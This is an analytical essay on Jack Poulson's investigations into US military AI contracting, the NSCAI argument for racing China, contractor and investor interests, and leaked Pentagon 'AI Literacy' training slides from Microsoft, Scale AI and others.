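# Jack Poulson on the AI race with China and the militarization of AI

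## Jack Poulson and the race argument he disputes

Jack Poulson is an American applied mathematician and former Google research scientist who investigates technology companies' business with armies, intelligence agencies and police. He runs Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit watchdog that collects and analyses government contracting records, and writes All-Source Intelligence, a newsletter on technology and national security. Much of his work concerns the militarization of AI, meaning the growing design, sale and use of AI for intelligence, targeting, weapons and other military work.

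People who favour that growth often argue that the United States and China are in a contest for AI supremacy which the United States must win. They use this race argument to support higher spending, faster military adoption or lighter regulation. Poulson mostly disputes it indirectly. He has published a great deal about who sells what to the Pentagon and much less about Chinese AI, so his background and the argument's exact claims help show how much of it his work addresses.

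### From Google to Tech Inquiry

Poulson earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2012 and then taught at Georgia Tech and Stanford. He joined Google in May 2016 and worked on the accuracy of search, including searches from outside the United States. In August 2018 he learned from the press that Google was secretly building a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, which would filter out material on dissidents, democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Poulson raised the matter with his managers, decided within weeks that he could not stay, and left on 31 August. He told The Intercept (2018) that he believed about five people had resigned over the project.

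Besides censorship, he objected that Google would have to keep user data on the Chinese mainland, within reach of security agencies that pursue activists and journalists. He also thought the project broke the company's own AI principles, which ruled out technology that contravenes accepted principles of human rights. In his resignation letter, he warned that other governments would point to Google's concessions in China and demand the same for their own security purposes. That last concern is not specific to China, and it is the closest of these to the work he has done since.

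In September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee that some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly, The Intercept (2018) reported. Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, confirmed to senators that the project existed but said no product was close to launch, according to Citi Newsroom.

Poulson's first public stand was against helping the Chinese state censor and watch its citizens. It put him on the same side as some of Beijing's harshest critics in Congress. Senator Mark Warner's office (2018), in *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google's Reported Plan*, published a letter of protest to Google whose signatories included Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton. Poulson gave up a job over the issue, which makes it hard to call him indifferent to Beijing's conduct. The episode is weaker evidence of how he views China as a military rival.

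Tech Inquiry came afterwards. The Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry* describes a project that draws on public contracting records from more than 30 countries allied with the United States. Poulson combines the purchasing data with relationships he tags by hand between agencies, contractors, officials and nonprofits, and adds leaked diplomatic cables, press investigations and books where he can. A contract notice on its own usually contains only a sum and a vague description. It becomes informative once a reader can see which office bought the service, who runs that office and which smaller firms do the subcontracted work.

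American and allied records can show what the Pentagon bought from Palantir, the data analytics company, but not what the Chinese army bought. A researcher who relies on these records will therefore learn a lot about the people making the race argument and very little about whether China is ahead.

Poulson is not a neutral auditor either, and does not claim to be. The institute's biography describes him as supporting civil society groups and technology workers who oppose abuses by the companies he studies, and LittleSis, a database of influential people and organizations, lists a whistleblower support group among Tech Inquiry's donors. He also relies on confidential sources, and a technology executive sued him over a story based on a leaked arrest report. A California trial court threw out the suit, and in January 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, was asking an appeals court to uphold that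 decision.

### The case for racing

China's government published a national plan for AI in 2017, with a timetable for leading the world by 2030. In *The Coming Global AI Conflict W/ Gilman Louie* (2023), a podcast interview, the American venture capitalist Gilman Louie treats that timetable as a plain statement of intent. He says China's "Sputnik moment" came when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a champion of the board game Go.

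Louie was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. On 1 March 2021 the commission delivered its final report, which sets out the race argument more fully than any other American document of the period. Schmidt and Work opened *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* by writing that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They also wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China."

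The argument conflates three independent claims: that China is a serious rival, that losing to it would be grave, and that the remedy is to buy more military AI from private firms.

NSCAI's *Final Report* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt put the American lead at one or two years, but stressed that this was his personal opinion. By 2025 he was writing in the *New York Times* that China had drawn level or was pulling ahead in several technologies, including at the AI frontier. Not everyone in his circle agreed. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said at Schmidt's annual AI exposition in Washington that "there is no tech scene in China". According to The Wire China, hardly anyone at the same event a year later would have repeated that, and speakers who had once put China up to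 three years behind were talking about its rise in open-source AI, chips, drones and robotics.

The claim that China is a serious competitor is well supported, and Karp's remark now looks wrong. Yet as estimates of China's position rose from negligible to level with the United States, the advice to move faster stayed the same. If proponents recommend the same purchases whether China is far behind or pulling ahead, their argument can't depend much on the estimate.

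The commissioners thought losing would be grave because software that perceives and acts faster than a person gives an advantage in any field, so a military without it could not keep up with drone swarms, missile attacks or automated cyber attacks. They also argued that advances in AI build on one another, so the first mover's advantage grows. On this reasoning, the United States could lose its technical edge over other armed forces within a decade. Schmidt and Work added a moral reason. They called China's use of AI for repression and surveillance a "chilling precedent" and feared that a Chinese lead would spread it. Poulson could hardly dismiss this concern, having resigned over a project that would have played a small part in that repression and surveillance.

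The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on non-military AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion more for domestic chip manufacturing and foresaw "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States".

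The commissioners' programme extended beyond weapons to include easier immigration for skilled workers, export controls on chip-making equipment and new oversight of government surveillance. They also asked Washington to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

Karp goes further on the role of private firms. In a book with Nicholas Zamiska, he calls on the software industry to take up the nation's most urgent problems, including the AI arms race, so that America and its allies keep their lead. Palantir has benefited from that view. In *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, Bloomberg Government (2026) reported on a memo in which the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave Palantir's Maven Smart System stable, long-term funding. Every American regional command already uses the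 system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone and satellite imagery and later to targeting. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, a decision Schmidt described to senators as an "aberration" in the industry. He was right, as Google has since signed an AI deal with the Pentagon despite resistance from employees such as Alex Turner, a researcher who recounts the fight in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

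People who talk of an AI race mean different things by it. Louie distinguishes leading from winning, because winning implies a game that ends. In March 2025 Schmidt, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data and AI contractor Scale AI, warned that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI could backfire (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). Wang and Schmidt evidently think the United States can compete hard in AI without a crash programme to build the most powerful system first. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Rodriguez that the two countries are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, since AI takes only about 1% of the American defence budget. Kyle Chan, who did not deny that China is a competitor, told a House committee that it "is pursuing a different approach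 to AI", which raises the question of whether the two countries have the same goal.

A reader could accept that China is close behind and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, yet reject the third claim, that the United States should therefore buy more from American contractors. That reader might put the money into chip controls, public laboratories, or agreements with Beijing like those the commissioners themselves proposed for nuclear weapons. The third claim needs its own defence, and Poulson's criticism of the commission applies most strongly to it.

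### Poulson against the commission

*AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise* (O'Brien, 2021), an Associated Press story published the day the commission released its final report, includes criticism from Poulson. In the full text, carried by Japan Today, he said the absence of human rights groups and rank-and-file technologists made it easier for the commission to frame the issue as democracy against authoritarianism and avoid harder topics, such as the use of AI on the US-Mexico border. He also objected to the presence of technology chiefs, who he said sit on such bodies as experts but are also "acting in the interests of their companies" and "don't want significant regulation or antitrust enforcement."

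Poulson was largely right about the commission's membership. NSCAI listed 15 commissioners, and none came from a human rights organization. Four were serving executives of companies that compete for federal cloud computing contracts: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. A fifth, Schmidt, had previously worked at Google. The rest included university leaders, a former communications regulator and a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The panel had technical knowledge, but no one on it spoke for ordinary engineers, such as those whose protests had just pushed Google out of Project Maven.

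But members of Congress from both parties picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, including Catz, Jassy and Horvitz, and the defense and commerce secretaries picked the others. If the list was lopsided, the blame belongs first to the elected politicians who asked large contractors for advice on what the government should buy.

It is harder to show that the membership produced the framing. NSCAI's *Preface* quotes the commission's legal mandate, which was to advance AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States" and to study national competitiveness and technological advantage, as well as ethics and the risks of military use. A commission with those instructions would still have written a good deal about China if three of its members had been civil liberties lawyers. The argument has also had sponsors that don't sell cloud computing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold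 Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's thinking to a cluster that included Schmidt and his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, but also RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, both of which received money from the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy. Poulson's explanation probably accounts for some of the framing, but it can't account for all of it.

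His point about the border holds up better, though the commissioners did address the subject. They gave border security two sentences in the summary of their civil liberties chapter, NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*. They wrote that AI surveillance could make the government more efficient at borders and ports of entry, and that automated screening must not impermissibly single people out by characteristics such as race or religion. Mexico does not come up, and the commissioners said they would not "draw all of the lines" on what is permissible. They did ask Congress to require human rights assessments of new AI systems, but only for systems used on Americans, which on its face leaves out most of the people border surveillance is meant to catch. "Skirting" seems a fair word for this. Poulson has continued to cover the subject, reporting in June 2025 that Clearview AI, a facial recognition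 company, had signed its first direct contracts with the Border Patrol, one of them for the Yuma sector on the Mexican border.

The commissioners defended their work as open and consultative. They called themselves a diverse group, a phrase that Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) repeated in their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress. They said they had consulted many civil society groups, ethicists and academics in hundreds of discussions. They had streamed five public sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and released more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests. These efforts were real, but the commissioners left out that a judge had compelled them to open their meetings and records further, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, challenged their secrecy. Consultation also gave people less power than membership, because an ethicist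 invited to speak could inform the text but could not vote on it or refuse to sign it.

Other critics objected to the substance of the result. The American Civil Liberties Union called some recommendations useful but wanted civil rights protections in place before agencies deployed the systems widely. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman listed six premises that the commissioners had never examined and discussed them with Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*.

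The remaining charge is self-interest. Moore and Horvitz took the problem seriously enough to abstain from the section on government partnerships with the private sector. O'Brien mentioned no abstention by Catz or Jassy. VentureBeat quoted Jassy urging Congress to act on the report with "meaningful urgency". The commissioners proposed a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, but they proposed public money and shared computing in response, and the executive summary contains no antitrust proposal. This fits what Poulson said about the executives' incentives, but it does not show that they exaggerated the threat from China, since a person can profit from a warning and also believe it. Contracting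 records can supply some evidence of how much their industry stood to gain.

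## Who profits: the contract records and the Taiwan recording

Poulson first counted the contracts to answer the complaint that technology companies were refusing to work for the military. After Google gave up Project Maven, the political scientist Amy Zegart warned of a "growing gulf" between Silicon Valley and Washington in *The divide between Silicon Valley and Washington is a national-security threat*, published by CISAC, a Stanford research centre. By Poulson's account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and various executives were harsher, between them calling Google's refusal of weapons work "treasonous" and a danger to national security.

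### Counting the contractors

For *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) went through federal procurement database records from the start of 2016 to July 2020. He examined the dealings of 22 organizations with 26 agencies, including the Air Force, the FBI and the border police. Not all of the organizations were technology companies; Deloitte and Johns Hopkins University were also on the list.

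Poulson first had to decide how to measure a contract's value. Each entry has an obligated amount, which the government has legally committed, and a ceiling, the most it may spend under the contract. A middle figure counts the options an agency has taken up so far. When the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the JEDI cloud computing contract in October 2019, the obligated amount was zero, the guaranteed minimum was $1 million, and the ceiling was $10 billion.

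Poulson thought it was a serious mistake to treat any one of these figures as the true value, so he used rankings instead of dollar totals. For each agency, he added up a company's awards, ranked the company against all other vendors by each of the three measures, and kept the highest rank. IBM ranked second at Customs and Border Protection by obligated amount, third by the middle figure and 19th by ceiling, so he recorded it as second. Because agencies often buy Amazon's or Microsoft's products through resellers, he also searched the contract descriptions for product names and estimated how much of each sale reached the company.

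Only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police contracts. Even Google, which had dropped its drone work, had just won a cloud contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Poulson concluded that stories of a massive divide were "anecdotal and qualitatively false".

Poulson had a convincing answer to the charge of a boycott, but his rankings are a much weaker guide to who gains from military AI. Keeping the best of three ranks overstates every company's position, and a rank can reflect money that is never paid. Microsoft came second at the Defense Information Systems Agency entirely because of the ceiling on the JEDI contract, which the Pentagon cancelled in July 2021. Much of the business was also mundane, and selling Windows to an army doesn't show that engineers are willing to build it a targeting system.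 Poulson attributed 6,860 resold awards to Microsoft, of which only 443 were for cloud computing, and his search terms for the company included "windows licenses".

Eric Lofgren made the best-known objection in *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?*, published on his defence procurement blog, Acquisition Talk. He granted that Silicon Valley had not completely abandoned national security, but thought Poulson had "asked all the wrong questions". Companies care how much the government pays relative to their other revenue, he argued, and Poulson had not reported that. He estimated that Microsoft received between $100 million and $500 million a year from the government, and that its 2019 obligations were less than 0.5% of its revenue. In a quick search for Amazon, he found $16 million in 2020. He argued that such small sums would not persuade a large company to take on the difficulty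 of winning government work. Olney (2019) had made a similar argument in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, before Poulson's report appeared.

Lofgren found it unclear why Poulson had left out the dollar amounts. Poulson had explained this at length, but his explanation doesn't fully justify the omission, since he could have published a low and a high figure for each company. Lofgren's objection also challenges the view that money drives the race argument, because if military work is a negligible part of Microsoft's and Amazon's business, their executives have only a weak financial reason to exaggerate the threat from China.

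### What the subcontracts add

A prime award is a contract the government signs directly with a company, and a subaward is the part of the work the company passes to another firm. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Poulson (2021) used official subaward records, which he did not have for the earlier rankings. He found three prime awards to ECS Federal, a government contractor, and used descriptions of the subcontractors' work to tie each award to Project Maven.

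ECS passed $31.6 million to Microsoft, $25.2 million to the image recognition start-up Clarifai, $24.2 million to Palantir, $19.2 million to Amazon and $5.6 million to Scale AI. The AI and analytics subawards Poulson lists total about $198 million across 33 firms. Microsoft was to automate the analysis of drone footage covering wide areas, and Clarifai's work included facial recognition. He wrote in The American Prospect, a magazine, that the network had been "hidden in plain sight". His list is incomplete, because it omits Google, which the Pentagon had confirmed worked on Maven under ECS.

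These records answer one half of Lofgren's objection, since the work was plainly military AI and well-known companies were doing it after Google's employees had protested against the same project. But the records support Lofgren's point about scale. Microsoft's Maven subawards, which ran over more than a year, equalled roughly 0.03% of its revenue of about $126 billion in the 2019 financial year. A sum of $25 million is far more significant for a start-up like Clarifai.

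Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, received $1.8 million for AI hardware under a Navy contract. Another firm was paid under the same contract to transport and repair a robotic vehicle that can carry a machine gun. Poulson wrote that he did not have enough evidence to conclude that Anduril had worked on the vehicle.

The subawards that bear most directly on the race argument came under an Air Force contract unrelated to Maven. The prime contractor passed about $6 million to the Center for Advanced China Research, which studies the internal politics of the Chinese Communist Party, and $700,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a prominent Washington think tank. Neither answered Poulson's questions. So some of the people who interpret China for the American public were also paid through a military contract. Poulson offers no evidence that the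 money changed anything they published.

### From millions to billions

In *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*, Poulson (2022) estimated that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had won $28.0 billion in American federal awards since the beginning of 2018, more than 98% of it from military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. He put Amazon's share at $10.2 billion, while the government's public spending website listed only $92.3 million. The figures differ because agencies keep many of the largest cloud contracts secret and because the website leaves out a legal category of agreements that includes the Army's contract for Microsoft's augmented reality goggles. Lofgren had warned that his own figure for Amazon might be low because of the secret contracts.

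But Poulson had to guess at most of the $28 billion. Four contracts account for about $23 billion of it:

| Contract | Buyer | Ceiling | What Poulson counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality goggles | Army | $22 billion | $5 billion for Microsoft |
| Commercial Cloud Enterprise | Intelligence agencies | "tens of billions" | $2 billion for each of the three companies |
| WILDANDSTORMY | National Security Agency | $10 billion | About $5.2 billion for Amazon |
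| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Defense Department | $9 billion | $2.25 billion for each of the three companies |

Poulson calls these estimates conservative, which is true relative to the contract ceilings, but they are generous relative to known spending. When he counted $5 billion for the goggles, the Army had committed $397 million, and the Pentagon had not yet awarded the Joint Warfighting contract. Nearly all of Alphabet's $4.26 billion comes from his assumption that the winners of two contracts would share the money equally, and he calls the figure especially volatile.

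Even if Microsoft did receive the whole $13.5 billion within the four and a half years Poulson studied, that would be $3 billion a year, or between 2% and 3% of its 2019 revenue. This is several times Lofgren's figure and not negligible, but it would not make Microsoft a defence company. Poulson was also surprised to find that subawards added an insignificant amount to the total. Subaward data is useful for finding out who works with whom on what, but it is a poor measure of how much the big tech companies earn.

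The Costs of War project at Brown University later estimated that large technology firms won military and intelligence contracts with ceilings of at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. Poulson's four contracts add up to a similar sum, $51 billion, if the intelligence agencies' "tens of billions" is counted as $10 billion. These totals are the most the government could spend under the contracts, though critics often quote them as though it had paid them. The Army's acquisition chief said the Army could spend less than half of the $22 billion for the goggles, and the Pentagon scrapped JEDI, which had a $10 billion ceiling. The $53 billion is evidence of the companies' incentives because it shows what they could hope to receive, but dividing it by their revenue can't refute Lofgren.

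Since then the business has grown most visibly at companies that Poulson ranked as modest players in 2020. In the summer of 2025 the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That figure is also a ceiling, and the Air Force's contract with Dataminr, which sells alerts drawn from social media and other public sources, is a better guide to money actually committed. By August 2025 the Air Force had obligated about $282 million under that contract, more than all the Maven subawards on Poulson's 2021 list combined.

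The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is putting more than $1 billion into defence technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and wants deregulation because the present system "locks [the founders of new companies] out". Anduril has published a 7,000-word case for changing how the Pentagon buys technology. Technology companies' backers now accuse the military of shutting the companies out, whereas in 2018 generals and executives accused technology companies of shunning the military.

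Lofgren's objection is weak for these firms, because Palantir earns a large part of its revenue from governments and Anduril's business is selling to them. If money explains some of the enthusiasm for the race argument, it probably explains more of it among specialist contractors and their investors than at Microsoft or Amazon, the companies Poulson's rankings had highlighted.

### "10x, like overnight"

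The best-known evidence about investors is a recording from a technology finance symposium that Poulson attended on 1 February 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank's Manhattan offices. One speaker, who gave his name only as Tom, was standing in for the president of America's Frontier Fund, which invests in technologies it considers strategically vital. Poulson later published audio of Tom talking with a group of attendees after the panel. The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* quotes Tom as saying, "If the China-Taiwan situation happens, some of our investments will 10x, like overnight."

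Tom explained this with what he called a choke point, a component he would not name. Its entire market is worth $200 million, but businesses worth $50 billion depend on it. If only China made it and a "kinetic event in the Pacific", meaning a war, cut off the supply, those businesses would pay almost anything for a substitute, and the value of any firm able to make one would rise sharply. The fund would profit only if it owned a producer, or a likely future producer, outside China.

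The Intercept objected that people at America's Frontier Fund were advising the government on how to handle a disaster from which the fund stood to gain. Gilman Louie, its co-founder and chief executive, had served with Eric Schmidt on the NSCAI and had earlier run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. At the time of the recording he sat on President Biden's Intelligence Advisory Board and the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. Schmidt and the investor Peter Thiel had supported the fund's creation, and its president, Jordan Blashek, had been an executive at Schmidt's philanthropic fund. America's Frontier Fund also led a White House-sponsored network of investors from the United States, Australia, India and Japan. It did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

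The recording is good evidence that someone at the fund had thought about what a war would do to its holdings, but not of much more. Nobody has published the speaker's full name or position, and he was promoting his firm to people in finance. He said some investments would rise tenfold but didn't mention the rest, which a war over Taiwan might ruin. GovCon Wire reported that the fund launched as a nonprofit, but the fund promised "once-in-a-generation returns for investors" on its website, so it is unclear how much of any gain would reach Louie, Schmidt or Thiel personally.

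The recording is not mainly about AI, and its connection to the AI race is through the chips that AI software depends on. GovCon Wire's *America's Frontier Fund to Invest in AI, Microelectronics* lists AI among the fund's areas of interest, along with new materials and quantum science. But The Intercept gives computer chips and rare earth minerals as examples of choke points, and Tom's reasoning depends on a physical good that a blockade can stop. American AI software would not become scarce if ships could not leave Shanghai.

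America's Frontier Fund also has a respectable defence, although it did not offer one to The Intercept. A second source of a critical component is most valuable in a crisis, when people most need it. The fund openly says that it considers geopolitics when deciding which technologies the country needs to lead in. A government that feared a war over Taiwan, and had no wish to profit from one, would want somebody to make the same investments as insurance, though "Tom" may have described them crassly.

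### Having an interest and acting on it

To show that the fund's interest shaped policy, one would need evidence of something its people did. The Intercept offers some, citing a *New York Times* report that the fund asked lawmakers for $1 billion. This is a clear case of using competition with China to seek public money, and it fits Poulson's view of the race argument well. But asking for money is far from advocating war, which no one does in the published remarks.

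The order of events also weakens a simple explanation based on greed. Louie and Schmidt argued for racing China in the commission's March 2021 report, and the fund dates from the same year. The argument came before the fund's holdings, so they can't have produced it, though both men already had other technology investments.

Still, conflict-of-interest rules exist because motives are hard to prove, so they don't require that proof. A presidential adviser on intelligence whose fund would gain from a war in the Pacific should disclose the holding and perhaps stay out of discussions of Taiwan, even if his advice is sincere. The Intercept does not report whether Louie did either, and we would learn more about the conflict from his disclosures and recusals than from another recording of Tom.

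The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry While Warning U.S* reports, based on tax filings, that a nonprofit Schmidt controls with his wife put nearly $17 million into an investment vehicle in 2019, while he was chairing the commission. The vehicle feeds a fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Hillhouse had led a $55 million investment round in Yitu, whose facial recognition technology China's Ministry of Public Security uses. In 2021, the commission's final report cited Hillhouse as an example of what the West was up against, calling it a "$60 billion behemoth". When the watchdog published its report in April 2024, the nonprofit's latest filing still valued the stake at over $16 million.

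The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director replied that they would be happy to help. Federal ethics rules bar officials from using staff time for personal purposes, so the request raises an ethics question, but the emails do not show what the staff recommended. Schmidt's think tank declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

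These findings are embarrassing for Schmidt, but they don't fit well with the idea that his financial interests drive his warnings. An investor in Chinese AI companies would lose money if Washington cut them off, and more if there were a war. According to a Chinese university's summary of one meeting on that trip, he said the United States should treat China as a competitor and not as an enemy. He had backed a fund that might gain from a rupture with China while holding a stake that would lose value. The sums are also small for a man of his wealth. He probably invested wherever he expected technology to grow, and didn't apply the warnings he gave Congress to his own portfolio.

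Poulson had argued more broadly in 2020 that the American security establishment openly criticizes companies for helping authoritarian governments only when those companies do little business with the Pentagon. He named Schmidt as someone it welcomed regardless, and pointed to Microsoft, which censored search results in China while selling heavily to the military. The claim fits Schmidt's case, but Poulson supports it with selected examples. The claim cannot be tested with his contract rankings, because they do not show which companies officials criticized.

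## The leaked Pentagon training slides

In 2024, Poulson found some evidence of how companies persuade agencies to buy, which is rarely found in contract records. He was searching Google for ties between Accrete, an AI company that works for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and The Wire Digital, which publishes The Wire China. The search led him to the files of Alethia Labs, a Virginia contractor that ran "AI Literacy" courses for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Alethia had put company slides, agendas, exercises and photographs from nine courses on its website, and Google had indexed them.

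Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* calls the files a leak, although the contractor, Alethia, had published them itself, apparently by accident. A Defense Department spokesperson confirmed that most of the documents came from a course for staff who buy technology, and said the way Alethia stored them had made them "accessible via internet search engines". Alethia took the files down without answering Poulson's questions.

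So the slides are very likely genuine. The spokesperson also said that companies gave briefings as part of the training. Scale AI, Microsoft and Palantir were therefore teaching AI to people who might later decide whether to buy it from them. Buyers do need to learn what is on the market, and these trainees needed help. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) quotes a welcome slide on which the presenter asked "Why should we care?", answered "We have to kill bad guys", and added, "We need to know what we're talking about… and we don't yet."

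### What the companies pitched

Scale AI labels data so that AI models can learn from it. For example, someone marks each tank in thousands of aerial photographs, and a model trained on them learns to find tanks. Under the heading "Do you have an AI ammo factory?", the company told its military audience that "curated and labeled datasets" were the "ammo" for "AI wars". It also wrote that 300 specialists in St. Louis produced 35,000 annotations of optical images, 20,000 of radar images and thousands of video every week for the military and intelligence agencies.

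These numbers come from Scale's own advertising, but they are plausible, since they work out at about 180 still-image annotations per specialist per week. They are stronger evidence of the militarization of AI than the slogan because they describe work the company said it was already doing. When Poulson asked for comment, Scale said it was proud to help the department "navigate the adoption of AI responsibly" and to take part in courses on what the technology can and cannot do. Some of its teaching was ordinary, such as a deck in which Scale explained how developers train a language model, using a request for children's films as the example.

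Microsoft's pitch caused more trouble. Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft technology specialist, presented it at a Space Force seminar in Los Angeles on 17 October 2023. On one slide he wrote that Azure OpenAI, the version of OpenAI's models that Microsoft sells through its cloud, could analyze images and video "for surveillance and security purposes". He also proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, software that helps commanders follow a battle and coordinate artillery and air strikes. The Intercept took this to mean that the military could use fake aerial images from DALL-E to teach its software to recognize, say, real tank columns.

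OpenAI's public terms still prohibited "military and warfare" uses at the time. The company removed that phrase about three months later.

Microsoft described the slide as showing "potential use cases" based on conversations with customers, and told The Intercept that it had not begun using DALL-E in this way. It did not explain why Kuhns had called the uses "common". OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had not discussed these uses with defence agencies. Heidy Khlaaf, a machine learning safety engineer, doubted the idea would work, because models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated material, and DALL-E could not reliably draw the right number of fingers. But Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who ran the Pentagon's generative AI task force and was a named contact in Microsoft's presentation, had recently suggested training drones on synthetic images. There was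 therefore some interest within the Pentagon, but there is no evidence of a purchase.

Both companies' answers could be true, because neither took responsibility for enforcing OpenAI's ban. A month before the seminar, Kuhns had said on a podcast that Microsoft let federal customers opt out of the guardrails on Azure OpenAI. OpenAI told Poulson that it offered no opt-outs from its own policies and referred him to Microsoft. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies would apply to anything the Pentagon bought through a Microsoft contract. In effect, the Pentagon could avoid OpenAI's ban by buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Poulson wrote that this gave OpenAI "plausible deniability". That describes the effect fairly, but he has no evidence that OpenAI set up the arrangement for that purpose.

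The slides could not show whether the Pentagon had used this route. Wired later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the department had been experimenting with the models through Microsoft as far back as 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. If that is right, the Pentagon got around the ban while it was still in force, but this would not show that anyone used DALL-E for battle management.

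### China in the sales pitch

Poulson opens his investigation with the story of a Chinese balloon, which he took from public sources rather than Alethia's files. Corey Jaskolski of Synthetaic, an AI company, wanted to find the balloon in satellite images. The satellite captures red, green and blue light in quick succession, so he expected a moving white balloon to appear as three overlapping blobs of colour. He drew that pattern, gave it to his software, and found the balloon over South Carolina shortly before an American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023.

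The feat made Synthetaic well known. At an Air Force conference in August, Microsoft executive Jason Zander announced a partnership with the company and demonstrated its software, using a DALL-E picture in place of the drawing. He searched for chalk maps of the United States and found one in the playground of a Milwaukee elementary school. Microsoft told Poulson that the demonstration only illustrated what was possible. OpenAI said it would not be comfortable with the military using its technology to monitor elementary schools.

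Seven months after the balloon came down, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CBS News that "there was no intelligence collection by that balloon". Poulson concludes that the spying allegations were "apparently overblown". This is a little too strong, because the defense secretary had accused China of attempting to spy on strategic sites, and Milley's statement is compatible with a failed attempt. Jaskolski's method also worked whatever the balloon was for. The episode shows that alarm about China can make a small company famous, but not that it won Synthetaic any business. The company began a short Air Force contract on the day of Zander's speech, so the speech can hardly have been the reason, and Poulson doesn't report why the Air Force chose Synthetaic.

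Accrete's work concerns China more directly. Its Argus software uses language models to read news, company registers and procurement databases, then maps the links between people and organizations. According to Accrete's slides, the software's main purpose was to trace the Chinese government's influence on American supply chains. One of its data sources was WireScreen, a database of Chinese company records built by The Wire Digital. David Barboza, a former Shanghai bureau chief of the *New York Times*, founded The Wire Digital, which had a three-year contract to help the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit look for Chinese money behind American defence technology. The Pentagon had awarded the company $275,400 so far and had not opened the contract to competition.

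Barboza and his company refused to discuss the partnership on the record. Poulson asked Accrete whether it had worked on offensive cyber operations, and it did not say. Poulson also mentions a covert CIA campaign that spread allegations about Chinese officials' hidden wealth. Barboza had won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the same subject. Mentioning the two together suggests a connection, but Poulson gives no evidence of one.

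These companies made money from the rivalry with China, but their sales are poor evidence that the race argument is a pretext. A government that wants to keep Chinese state money out of its suppliers needs to trace Chinese ownership whether or not there is a race for AI supremacy.

At several courses, Alethia handed out spreadsheets that wrongly listed Face++, a facial recognition program, as approved for government use. Face++ is made by Megvii, a Beijing company under American sanctions. At a course for Army special operations forces in the summer of 2023, the printed exercises took participants through the program step by step without naming its maker. At a later course, a team asked to invent an AI disaster imagined a contractor accidentally using a Chinese program that sent Pentagon data to Beijing. In the team's scenario, the responsible officer went to prison.

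Alethia did not explain the listing, and the Defense Department did not mention it in the statement that Poulson quotes. Nobody has shown that a participant gave Face++ anything sensitive. Still, the mistake suggests that the people training the military to adopt AI were not checking their tools very carefully, even for ties to the country the Pentagon calls its "top pacing challenge". They also circulated AI-written papers with basic errors. One paper credited Israel with an American cyber operation against the Islamic State.

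The slides are good evidence that companies expected talk of AI wars and Chinese influence to appeal to military buyers. They don't show whether it did, because no slide records why an official bought anything. Scale did not say who the "AI wars" would be against, and an army would also want labelled pictures of tanks for a war in the Middle East.

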